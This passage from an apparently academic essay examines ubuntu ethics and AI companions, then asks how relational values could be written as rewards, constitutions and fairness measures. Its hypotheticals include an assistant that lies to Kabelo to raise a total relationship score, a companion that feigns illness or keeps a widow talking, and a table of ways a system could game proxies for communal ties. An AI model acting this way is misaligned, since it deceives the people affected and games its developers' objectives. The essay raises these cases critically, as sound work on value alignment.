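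The first two steps depend heavily on the word "human". Only human beings can share *human* equality, so the second premise is true almost by definition. Reciprocity matters less than it seems to. A woman who nurses her father through advanced dementia may get nothing back from him, yet few people would deny that caring for him can make her a better person. Friedman could answer that the father is still human, but then his humanity, rather than reciprocity, explains the difference between him and Harmony.

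Even if we accept both premises, the verdict depends on a prediction that Harmony will crowd out Chuck's time with other people. She differs from a tomato patch because she may satisfy the wish for company that would otherwise send him out to meet people. If he sees his friends as often as before and gives Harmony the hours he used to spend watching television, the argument provides no objection to her.

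Ubuntu adds an objection to the usual worries about social robots. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey object to leaving old people with robots because human contact reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. Their objection would be weaker if a robot's owner stayed healthy and cheerful. Friedman would still object, because the owner would have lost chances to become a better person, perhaps without noticing.

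Friedman also considers robots that bring people together. Engineers designed a robot called Kaspar to help autistic children become more open to other people. Other social robots drew residents of a community for older adults into a shared space and prompted conversations between them. Friedman accepts that robots may help in this way, but says the residents would become more fully human through one another, not through the robot. This seems right, and it means Friedman does not object to robots that increase human contact. But Kaspar's makers worry that some children might find the robot more comfortable than people and become less open to them, so Friedman's reasoning could support or oppose the same robot, depending on its effect.

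### Comfort that asks for nothing

Many people now talk to software that, unlike Harmony, has no body. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) asks what happens to relational personhood when chatbots that "simulate but do not share in human social life" take part in everyday interactions. Naidoo, who teaches information systems in Johannesburg, adapted the paper for a wider audience in Wits University's *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (2026), which ITWeb published in full.

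The article's central claim is that "mimicry is not mutuality". A chatbot can sound compassionate, but it isn't vulnerable and has no obligations to anyone. Naidoo adds that people grow through the difficult parts of relationships, such as misunderstanding, compromise and repair. A chatbot makes someone feel heard without requiring her to listen in return.

This leads to a different prediction from Friedman's. Suppose Zanele spends as much time with her friends as she did before she started talking to a chatbot, but has less patience with them because the chatbot never sulks or needs a favour. Her friendships are worse, even though the chatbot has not taken time from them. Naidoo fears that people who get used to systems that "reassure without sacrifice" will come to expect less of one another. One could equally predict that Zanele will expect more of her friends and be disappointed. Either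 change would damage the friendships, and measuring the hours she spends with people would not reveal it.

Naidoo also objects on grounds of fairness. Banks, shops and phone companies are automating more of their service, but customers with money and connections can usually still reach a person: "Some people still get people. Others get systems." This objection doesn't depend on how users behave, so it would hold even if the customers who got systems spent the whole evening with their families. It would also apply to a very good system, as long as only the rich could choose to avoid it.

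According to Naidoo, AI may strengthen relationships if institutions use it to support human judgement and extend their own reach while keeping people central, but it will probably weaken them if institutions mainly want to save on staff. The verdict on a particular chatbot therefore depends on who introduces it and why.

### The company behind the companion

Segun gives even more weight to companies' motives in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*. He argues that communal relationships and human dignity are at risk because companies mostly adopt AI to make money and think about ethics afterwards. He adds that many of these companies depend on poorly paid workers in poorer countries to label their data. On his view, a chatbot could make its user a kinder neighbour and still violate ubuntu because of how the company treated the people who helped build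 it.

However, Segun thinks some robots could join our moral circle. He prefers Metz's version of the ethic, in which a being can take part in a communal relationship merely as its object. He infers that care robots, robot nannies and "possibly sex robots" could qualify, because people identify with them and show solidarity towards them. He thinks weapons and self-driving cars are unlikely to qualify. Metz would probably not accept this inference, because he requires such an object to have a good of its own.

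These two parts of Segun's paper are consistent, since a company can exploit people through something they love. But they show that the word "ubuntu" settles little by itself. Friedman starts from personhood and concludes that nobody can have a humane relation with Harmony, while Segun starts from communal relationship and leaves open whether such a robot might belong to the community.

### Arguments from custom

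Sex robots have also drawn objections based on African traditions. The collection Okyere-Manu edited in 2021 has two chapters on them. Her own, *Shifting Intimate Sexual Relations from Humans to Machines*, takes what its subtitle calls an African indigenous ethical perspective. Herbert Moyo's, *The Death of Isintu in Contemporary Technological Era*, is about the Ndebele. *Isintu* roughly means a people's traditional ways.

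An appeal to custom can support a verdict against sex robots without predicting that their owners will withdraw from other people. Suppose a community holds that sex belongs in marriage, and that marriage joins two families and continues a line of descent. A robot can do neither, so a man who has sex with one breaks the custom even if he still spends time with his neighbours. One could also object that building a machine in human form for sex turns the human body, which many Africans regard as sacred, into an object. This objection would apply even if the owner kept up his friendships.

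Such arguments are therefore firmer than Friedman's, but they persuade fewer people. An outsider can ask why the community's custom should bind her, and a member can point out that customs about marriage have changed before. The arguments also apply as much to a disabled man with no prospect of a partner as to Chuck, and some people who value the custom will hesitate to condemn the disabled man.

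### A robot that belongs to the group

Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, also relies on how people live but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He takes Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities and applies it to machines. A robot that serves coffee has to suit the way local people drink coffee together, or it will fail at its job. The same hardware can therefore be a different kind of robot in a different community.

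In an individualistic society, companies build robots to serve one person, for example as a companion for someone lonely in a city flat. Coeckelbergh thinks a robot in a community shaped by ubuntu would have a social role, get its goals from the group, and help people because they are part of the group. He expects people in such a community to be unlikely to accept companion robots, because they still feel they can find company among themselves.

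Coeckelbergh expects people to refuse the robot, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. His reason for expecting this holds only where neighbours still keep each other company, and he allows that southern and eastern Africa may already be "post-Ubuntu" to the extent that they are Westernized. He thinks the West needs ubuntu robots most, because they could help people there question their individualism.

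Coeckelbergh's proposal also raises the question of what the robot should do when the group is wrong. Suppose a young woman's relatives want her to leave college and marry, and instruct the household robot to keep raising the subject. The robot has a social role and gets its goals from the family, as he suggests. He says that not everything is permissible and that people should evaluate the changes robots make, but he gives no rule that would protect her. Metz's principle would probably forbid the relatives from using the robot this way, because it requires them to coordinate with her rather than subordinate her.

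Jecker and colleagues welcome robots into the community in a stronger sense, since they think a robot like Klara could be a person. They even avoid the word "user" for the girl Klara lives with. But they say today's robots are not like Klara. They agree with the sociologist Sherry Turkle that social robots can and do damage human relationships, and they put part of the blame on companies that design robots for profit. They deny only that this damage is inevitable. Friedman could accept nearly all of what they say about current robots. Her argument covers only current technology, and she leaves open how we should regard a robot that really had human capacities.

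### Whether people will withdraw

These verdicts therefore depend heavily on whether companions make people see less of each other. The writers cite only weak evidence that they do. Bryson points out that time is finite, so time spent with a robot is taken from something else, but that may be television rather than other people. Friedman also cites a study by Sangseok You and Lionel Robert, who found that workers can become attached to robots and that teams of humans and robots may split into competing subgroups. This suggests that attachment to a machine can affect ties between people, but colleagues competing at work are in a very different situation from a lonely person at home.

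Segun supports his claim about isolation with University of Utah research, according to which young adults who use social media are three times as likely to suffer from depression. The figure doesn't cover companions, which hold a conversation, or measure time with other people, which is what his prediction concerns. It may also reflect depressed people turning to social media more often.

The same problem would affect a survey of AI companion use. Suppose daily users spent five hours a week with friends and family, and everyone else spent ten. Companions could have drawn people away from each other, or isolated people might have been more likely to want a companion. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give companions to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and compare how each half's social life changed.

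They would also have to measure human contact, not just loneliness. Although many people would call a companion a success if it made its users less lonely, Friedman would not, because someone who no longer feels lonely may have less reason to go out, and on her view a man who is content with Harmony still lacks what he most needs. If a trial found that loneliness and human contact both fell, a doctor might recommend the companion, while Friedman would have better grounds for her objection than she has now. Testing Naidoo's prediction would require a different measure, such as asking the volunteers' friends whether the volunteers had become worse listeners.

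A short trial might also miss the effect, since friendships can take years to lapse. An average could hide it too, if companions led shy people to practise conversation and sociable people to stay at home. If Coeckelbergh is right that a robot's role depends on the life around it, a result from Texas may not hold in a township where neighbours drop in unannounced. Researchers would need to run the trial in African communities before drawing conclusions about how companions affect ubuntu there.

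### A widow and her companion

Mrs Dlamini is 74 and lives alone in a small South African town. Her husband died two years ago, and her children work overseas. She talks to a companion system on her phone for an hour every evening. The table shows what each argument seems to imply about three versions of her life. The verdicts are inferences, because none of these writers discusses her case.

| Argument | The system replaces her ties | The system restores her ties | No human tie is available |
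|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Morally concerning, because she has fewer chances to become more fully human | Acceptable, though only the human ties develop her character | No objection, because there is nothing to crowd out |
| Naidoo | Objectionable, because she gets comfort without mutuality | Acceptable if people stay central | A poor substitute for care that somebody should have provided |
| Segun | Objectionable, especially if a company profits from her isolation | Acceptable unless the company exploits her or its workers | Depends on how the company treats her and its workers |
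| Coeckelbergh | A threat to the community | A good role for a robot, if the group gives it that role | Unclear, because there is no group to give it a role |
| Jecker and colleagues | A badly designed system | The kind of design they want | Unclear, because today's systems are not like Klara |

In the first version, Mrs Dlamini used to go to choir practice on Tuesdays and phone her sister on Sundays. She now does neither, because the companion is easier company. All five arguments count against this, but they differ on who is at fault. On Friedman's account, Mrs Dlamini is failing in an obligation to enter into community. This seems harsh if the choir stopped offering her a lift once its members heard that she had "someone to talk to". In that case, the members have neglected their own obligations under ubuntu. The developer may be most to blame if it designed the companion to keep her talking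 when she mentioned going out.

The verdict also depends on which ties she has lost. If she has stopped seeing a nephew who visited only to borrow from her pension, she hasn't lost a humane relation, though a researcher who counted only her hours with people would record a harm.

In the second version, the companion remembers that her sister is having an operation and suggests a call. It asks how choir practice went, and says goodnight early on Tuesdays so that she can get there. She now sees more people than in the months after the funeral. Nobody listed in the table has a reason to object, and they could all recommend the design. But not every way of bringing this about is acceptable. If the system pretended to be unwell so that she would go out, it would be deceiving her for her own good, and Metz counts deception as unfriendly.

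The companion might also speak in her late husband's voice. *Should we communicate with the dead to assuage our grief?* argues from ubuntu that people may use griefbots, digital representations of the dead, and that the bereaved can have meaningful relationships with them. Many African traditions count the dead as members of the community, which may seem to favour griefbots, but a woman who believes that her husband is now an ancestor who can still hear her may regard the griefbot as an impostor. Ubuntu could support either response, depending on whether she takes the voice for her husband or for something more like a photograph.

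The arguments lead to different verdicts in the third version. Mrs Dlamini is now bedridden on a remote farm, her sister has died, her children don't call, and no one visits. Friedman's argument no longer gives any reason to object. Talking to the companion still can't make her more fully human, but it doesn't displace any human relationships. She can hardly be obliged to enter a community she can't reach. If the companion comforts her, it would be cruel to take it away for the sake of her moral development.

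Naidoo would ask why nobody visits Mrs Dlamini. A human tie is usually available, since her children could call or the municipality could send somebody, but they have decided not to. Naidoo warns that simulated care may sell well because real care is scarce. If the municipality gives Mrs Dlamini a companion and then cancels its plan to hire a visitor, the companion has replaced a tie she was about to have. This is also crowding out, but an official caused it, and a trial that followed only the users would not detect it.

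This objection is about the municipality, so it doesn't imply that Mrs Dlamini should put down the phone. It also doesn't settle how the municipality should spend a limited budget. Suppose it can either pay one visitor to spend two hours a week with each of 20 people or provide companions for all 500 people in the district who live alone. The visitor could offer each of the 20 a real relationship, but the other 480 would get nothing. The companions would give all 500 some comfort, though on Friedman's and Naidoo's accounts none of them would have a relationship with their companion. Both writers give the municipality a reason to regret choosing the companions, but neither says how many people would have to be comforted to justify leaving 20 without a visitor.

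## Turning ubuntu into fairness criteria and training objectives

Suppose the municipality does provide companions, and wants each one to do what Mrs Dlamini's did in the second version of her story, where it sent her back to her choir and her sister. The developer has to express this aim in a form that training can use, such as a score, a set of rated examples or a written instruction. The developer then needs a way to check that the finished system achieves it.

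### How developers give systems values

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviours, a reward function scores each one, and training favours whatever earns the most reward over time. Engineers can write the reward function by hand or, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how a human would rate a behaviour. For language models, raters usually compare two replies and choose the better one. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model.

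Ratings don't state the values behind them. If raters prefer the reply that tells Mrs Dlamini to ring her sister, the data don't show whether they value family or just dislike long chats with machines. In constitutional AI, developers write down a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticize and revise its own answers. *Living constitutions* (2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue with such a list. People can also help write it, as in one project involving Anthropic, where members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution.

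Fairness measures usually compare how a system's decisions affect different groups. Suppose the clinic's maternity model has equal error rates for villagers and farm workers, missing 10% of dangerous pregnancies and raising a false alarm in 10% of safe ones. If 100 in every 1,000 pregnancies are dangerous among villagers and 200 in every 1,000 among farm workers, then per 1,000 pregnancies the model gives villagers 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, and farm workers 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones. A warning is right half the time for a villager and about 69% of the time for a farm worker, so the model fails another plausible test of fairness, that warnings should be equally reliable for both groups. Somebody has to decide which measure suits the context, a problem that *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) connects with older philosophical debates about equality.

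### What a relational criterion would measure

The model could pass both tests and still damage relationships at the clinic. For example, nurses who used to spend fifteen minutes asking each farm worker how she was might now spend four minutes reading her score from a screen. They would give her less attention even though the model is no less accurate for her than for anyone else.

To detect this, the clinic would have to examine how nurses and patients treat each other over months, from both sides. It could ask whether nurses still explain their advice, whether women come back after a false alarm, and whether anyone listens when they object. In Metz's terms, it would look for signs of identity and solidarity, and for evidence that the model had made either harder.

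The clinic could turn one of these signs into a fairness measure by requiring nurses to spend equal time with both groups. Relational egalitarians, who think equality is about how people stand towards one another, would object. According to *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021), they reject even the rule that similar individuals should get similar treatment, because it reduces fairness to a pattern of distribution. A nurse could spend ten minutes with every patient and treat them all with contempt. The clinic can still use time as evidence of attention without equating the two, as a doctor uses a temperature as evidence of infection. The danger comes when someone rewards the nurse, or trains a system, for the minutes themselves, because either could then provide them without the attention.

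### Three relational proposals

Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic injustice* (2021) is an influential relational account of how algorithms harm people. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarizes it as locating the harm in relationships rather than in the properties of individuals, which makes it hard to reduce to a metric. Two banks could have the same refusal and error rates for loans, even though one operates in a town where people can challenge a refusal and the other in a town where it has ignored them for decades. A relational critic would need to know this history, which the customers know best. Birhane's approach therefore gives a developer reasons to consult different people, and sometimes to abandon a system, but no quantity to optimize.

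In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) try to make relational ethics more practical. Drawing explicitly on ubuntu, they propose four principles for building trust: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means explaining a system's purpose and the values behind it from the start. They then say what each principle requires at every stage of development, from choosing the system's goal to monitoring it in use.

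The main illustration is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would define success together, for example as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. They would also help design tests for ways the system could go wrong. Besides checking whether it recommends the wrong drug, as ordinary testers might, they would check whether a doctor could use its recommendation to coerce a patient.

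This procedure is usable, and the question about coercion could reveal a harm that an accuracy test would miss. But the numbers it produces measure prescriptions and delays, and Amugongo and colleagues say they offer no operational metrics for trust. They illustrate the procedure with scenarios rather than a trial. The procedure also doesn't determine how much delay the group should accept to prevent one inappropriate prescription.

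*Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes a framework called Relate, which draws on posthumanist theory, feminist ethics and the philosophy of embodiment rather than on ubuntu. The paper acknowledges that Relate grew mainly out of Western traditions. Relate sorts interactions with AI into four tiers, from tool use to a deep relational bond, and assigns companies more duties at higher tiers. A sample assessment places the companion app Replika, as it was before February 2023, in the top tier. Under Relate, Replika's maker would have had to tell users that the app was designed to produce attachment, and to support them before changing its personality.

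The framework comes with the bold claim that preference optimization "cannot represent relational ethics at all". One argument is that a preference is something a user would choose if asked, while a relational obligation can arise from a system's design without anyone choosing it. Another is that raters judge single replies, but attachment and dependence develop over months. A third is that training merges the ratings of people who disagree, although disagreement is an important part of moral reasoning.

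The point about time is a good criticism of the usual practice. Each evening's reply to Mrs Dlamini may be kind and helpful, and after a hundred of them she may still have no reason to go out. However, raters could compare two month-long records and say which companion did more to keep her in touch with her sister. The obligation isn't a preference, but raters can judge how well systems meet it by comparing them, and developers can train on comparisons. The difficulties are that such ratings would be slow and expensive, and that the records wouldn't show how the sister felt.

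Relate doesn't yet provide an alternative score. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that nobody has validated a method for assigning interactions to its tiers. It also compares Relate with seven existing governance frameworks, which average 0.08 out of 1 on relational ethics. Relate scores high, but its designers chose the dimensions.

### Models and benchmarks that use ubuntu

A search of recent papers turned up no reward function, fairness metric or training constitution derived from ubuntu, though one may exist. The closest thing to a tested ubuntu model is Karabo, a counselling chatbot that Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues built in South Africa and describe in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026).

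Forane and colleagues cut a synthetic collection of about 31,000 counselling sessions down to 5,711 short exchanges. An OpenAI model then rewrote the counsellor's lines in five steps. It made them fit ubuntu, simplified the English, removed clinical terms such as "depression", and added Bible verses and African proverbs where these seemed to help. The team then trained a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to imitate the results.

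Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten dialogues on a five-point scale. The steps for ubuntu, simpler English and clinical terms received a combined score of 3.82, the proverbs step 3.86 and the scripture step 2.36. One psychologist said they would not generally bring religion into their practice. Forane and colleagues took the low score as a sign of Western professional norms and of the need for cultural adaptation. This interpretation makes the case for the scripture step hard to refute, since a high score would presumably have supported it too.

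The project shows that developers can give a model a style that some experts associate with ubuntu, but it is weaker evidence that the model follows an ubuntu ethic. The paper defines ubuntu through connectedness, competency and consciousness, but when describing the rewriting, it explains "the 3Cs" as control, commitment and challenge, which come from theories of resilience. The automated scores for the finished chatbot measured whether its replies were natural, clear and coherent, and no real users took part.

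One of Karabo's test conversations contains a conflict of duties. A young person who has just left school is supporting the whole family and also wants to "live a bit". Karabo replies that it is fine to want to enjoy life and suggests finding a balance. The advice is kind and probably sensible, but it leaves the user to work out how much money to keep.

Other projects use ubuntu for evaluation. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) judges the career advice that models give in ten African countries by criteria drawn from ubuntu, namely collective well-being, community involvement and relational success. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) present *UbuntuGuard*, a safety benchmark that began with hostile queries from 155 experts. They tested 13 models and found that English-centred benchmarks overestimate how safe models are in African languages. The benchmark tests whether a model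 recognizes harm under policies that suit the local context, so a model could do well on it without applying ubuntu to a question such as what a daughter owes her mother.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists general tests of machine morality, including some based on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, but none based on ubuntu. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, came closer by including a dilemma with ubuntu in mind, in which Onyx has a chance to study abroad but a community project depends on them. Tlaie had two models, one of which was also among those tested, sort the answers into schools such as act utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and found that the same model's answers often moved from one school to another. Those models are now old, and the method would need changing to test ubuntu,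 because two answers can belong to the same school but disagree about whether Onyx should go.

### Two formulas for a family lunch

Someone who wanted to train a model on Metz's principle might start from *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which suggests that ubuntu could justify a decision that "favours the action that enhances communal relationships". An engineer could easily read this as an instruction to maximize communal relationships. Reinforcement learning encourages that reading because, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observes, such systems are probably easier to align with moral theories that, like them, maximize something over time.

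Suppose Palesa asks an AI assistant to organize a lunch for her three siblings. Under policy A, it invites all of them, and the afternoon is pleasant but a little tense. Under policy B, it falsely tells her brother Kabelo that she has cancelled the lunch. The other two, who find Kabelo tiresome, have a wonderful time without him. The numbers below are invented, and r is the quality of Palesa's relationship with each sibling after the lunch.

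| Policy | Kabelo | Second sibling | Third sibling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invite everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B: deceive Kabelo | −4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

A maximizer follows this formula:

choose the policy with the highest r₁ + r₂ + r₃

It chooses B, because 12 is more than 9. Metz's requirement to honour relationships needs a different formula:

choose the policy with the highest r₁ + r₂ + r₃, but only from policies where rᵢ ≥ L for every innocent person i

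If the limit L is 0, Kabelo's score of −4 rules out B, so the assistant chooses A. The second formula still maximizes, but only among policies that mistreat nobody. This is close to Metz's definition of honouring.

An engineer might try to get the same result with a penalty, which is easier to add to an ordinary reward. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes a similar method for software that defends computer networks, where the software earns its normal reward plus a weighted bonus for aligned actions. If the assistant loses 4 points for each deception, B's total falls to 8 and A wins. But suppose Palesa has three other siblings who would each enjoy the lunch more without Kabelo. A's total is now 12 and B's is 24 − 4 − 4, or 16, so the assistant deceives him again, and a large enough family would outweigh a penalty of any size.

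A constraint doesn't have this weakness and is no harder to write down. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) defines an "alignment verifier", a function that gives any sequence of events a 1 if it is aligned with human interests and a 0 if it isn't. The verifier is separate from the reward, so a high reward can't compensate for a 0. The formal problem is to find a reward whose best policies also pass the verifier.

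### What the constraint still needs

The engineer has to build into the verifier the moral judgement she hoped to get from the principle, starting with the limit L. Suppose that telling Kabelo his burnt pudding was delicious scores −1. If L is 0, the assistant is not allowed to help Palesa tell this small lie. If L is −5, policy B passes and the assistant deceives Kabelo about the lunch. A limit of −2 would forbid the serious lie and allow the small one, but −2 doesn't follow from the words "very unfriendly".

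The scores also don't measure how people treat each other, which is what Metz's restriction concerns. If Palesa honestly tells Kabelo that she wants a smaller lunch this year, he may be just as hurt as he would be by the lie, and their relationship score may also fall to −4. The engineer therefore needs a separate measure of treatment that rates the lie as worse than the honest refusal even when both have the same effect on Kabelo.

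The engineer also needs a way to test whether someone is innocent. Metz permits unfriendly treatment when it is necessary to counteract someone's own unfriendliness and is proportionate to it. If Kabelo hit their mother at the last lunch, keeping the address from him may be justified. But the assistant has only Palesa's word for this, and a user who learned that an accusation could get the assistant to deceive someone would have a reason to make one. The engineer could forbid the assistant to lie to anyone because of an accusation, but let it withhold an address. This would protect Kabelo from being lied to because of a false accusation, but it could fail to protect someone hiding from a violent relative who keeps asking where she is.

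Systems also make mistakes, so the engineer has to decide how many breaches to tolerate. If the assistant holds a million conversations a day and wrongly deceives someone in one out of every thousand, it deceives a thousand people a day. But demanding zero risk might stop it from sending any invitations. Sometimes every option breaches the limit, as may happen when a car can't avoid hitting somebody. The formula then selects nothing, and the engineer has to add another rule, perhaps to choose the option that treats the worst-treated person least badly.

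The hardest task is finding measurable proxies for identity and solidarity. The table lists some possible proxies for Palesa's family and shows how a system rewarded for each one could produce it without improving the relationship.

| Part of a communal relationship | A possible proxy | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of oneself as part of a "we" | How often the siblings write "we" | Draft their messages for them |
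| Enjoying belonging | A monthly question about closeness | Ask it just after a birthday party |
| Coordinating with others | Number of shared meals | Nag people into meals they would rather skip |
| Attending to others' good | Questions siblings ask each other | Supply a script of questions |
| Improving others' condition | Favours done | Leave small problems unsolved so that somebody has to help |
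| Sympathy and concern for others' sake | Reasons people give for helping | Suggest suitable reasons |

Computer scientists have already trained agents with a reward that depends on how the agents affect each other. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each agent earns the team's reward plus a weighted sum of its causal influence on the others. Influence is relational and measurable, and it can help a team coordinate. But influence is a poor proxy for solidarity, because a domineering brother also has a lot of it over his family.

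Survey answers about values are not much better. *Is Ubuntu distinctly African?* (Steyn and Msweli, 2026) uses the World Values Survey to compare communal values in sub-Saharan Africa and the English-speaking world, and suggests that ubuntu may be one of several humane value systems. A high score for communal values would therefore not be specific to ubuntu, and it wouldn't show how respondents treat difficult relatives.

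No proxy is safe from gaming, but developers can make gaming harder. They could use several signs at once and keep some out of training for auditors to use as a check. They could also ask the person on the other side of the relationship. An assistant that scored well with Palesa and the two siblings at the lunch would look much worse if Kabelo were asked too.

### Whether written principles avoid the need for a score

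A defender of relational ethics can reply to skeptics that these difficulties don't prove it can't be coded, because nobody needs to put numbers on Palesa's siblings. A developer could write in a constitution, "Do not deceive an innocent person, even to bring other people closer together." The model would draft the message to Kabelo, compare it with this sentence, and rewrite it. It wouldn't need a formula for friendliness to do this, because a language model can recognize an obvious lie without one.

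The reply largely rebuts the claim that ubuntu would have to become a quantity to maximize. Constitutional training often does produce a score, because the model's judgements about which answer better fits the principles can replace human ratings in the usual process. But maximizing that score means maximizing compliance with the text, which can include a rule against maximizing harmony. An answer that deceives Kabelo should get a low score however happy the other siblings are.

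Written principles leave the hard cases to interpretation, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats consistent interpretation by models as an open problem. Developers could add more detailed rules, but Anthropic's 2026 constitution, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), warns that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and contrasts them with judgement that can weigh competing considerations. Such judgement somewhat resembles that of the elders at the *lekgotla*, but the elders knew the families, while a model's judgement comes from its training data, which for most models is predominantly Western. If a constitution tells the model to "give some priority to family", it will, like the household robot, favour family by an amount that nobody chose.

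A developer could reduce this freedom by training the model on many worked cases. *MoralReason* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason within a chosen moral framework, with 680 scenarios and three frameworks. In principle she could add Metz's theory as a fourth. But she would need agreed answers for the cases, and Metz's writings don't supply them for the football and the farming tool. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) cautions against training models to converge on a single answer in such dilemmas, because this may suppress the relational and cultural trade-offs that responsible moral reasoning involves.

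To test whether an ubuntu constitution changes a model's decisions, developers could train three copies of the same model, one on Metz's principle, one on a rival such as Gyekye's common good, and one on a plain instruction to be kind and honest. People from several African communities could then judge the decisions without knowing which model made them. All three models would probably refuse to lie to Kabelo, so that case would reveal little. Cases like Onyx's would reveal more, because the plain instruction gives hardly any guidance there. If the model trained on Metz's principle answered such cases consistently, and its answers differed from the other models' in ways his theory explains, the principle would be affecting its decisions. If its answers changed with the wording of the question, the model would not have learned a determinate principle from the text.
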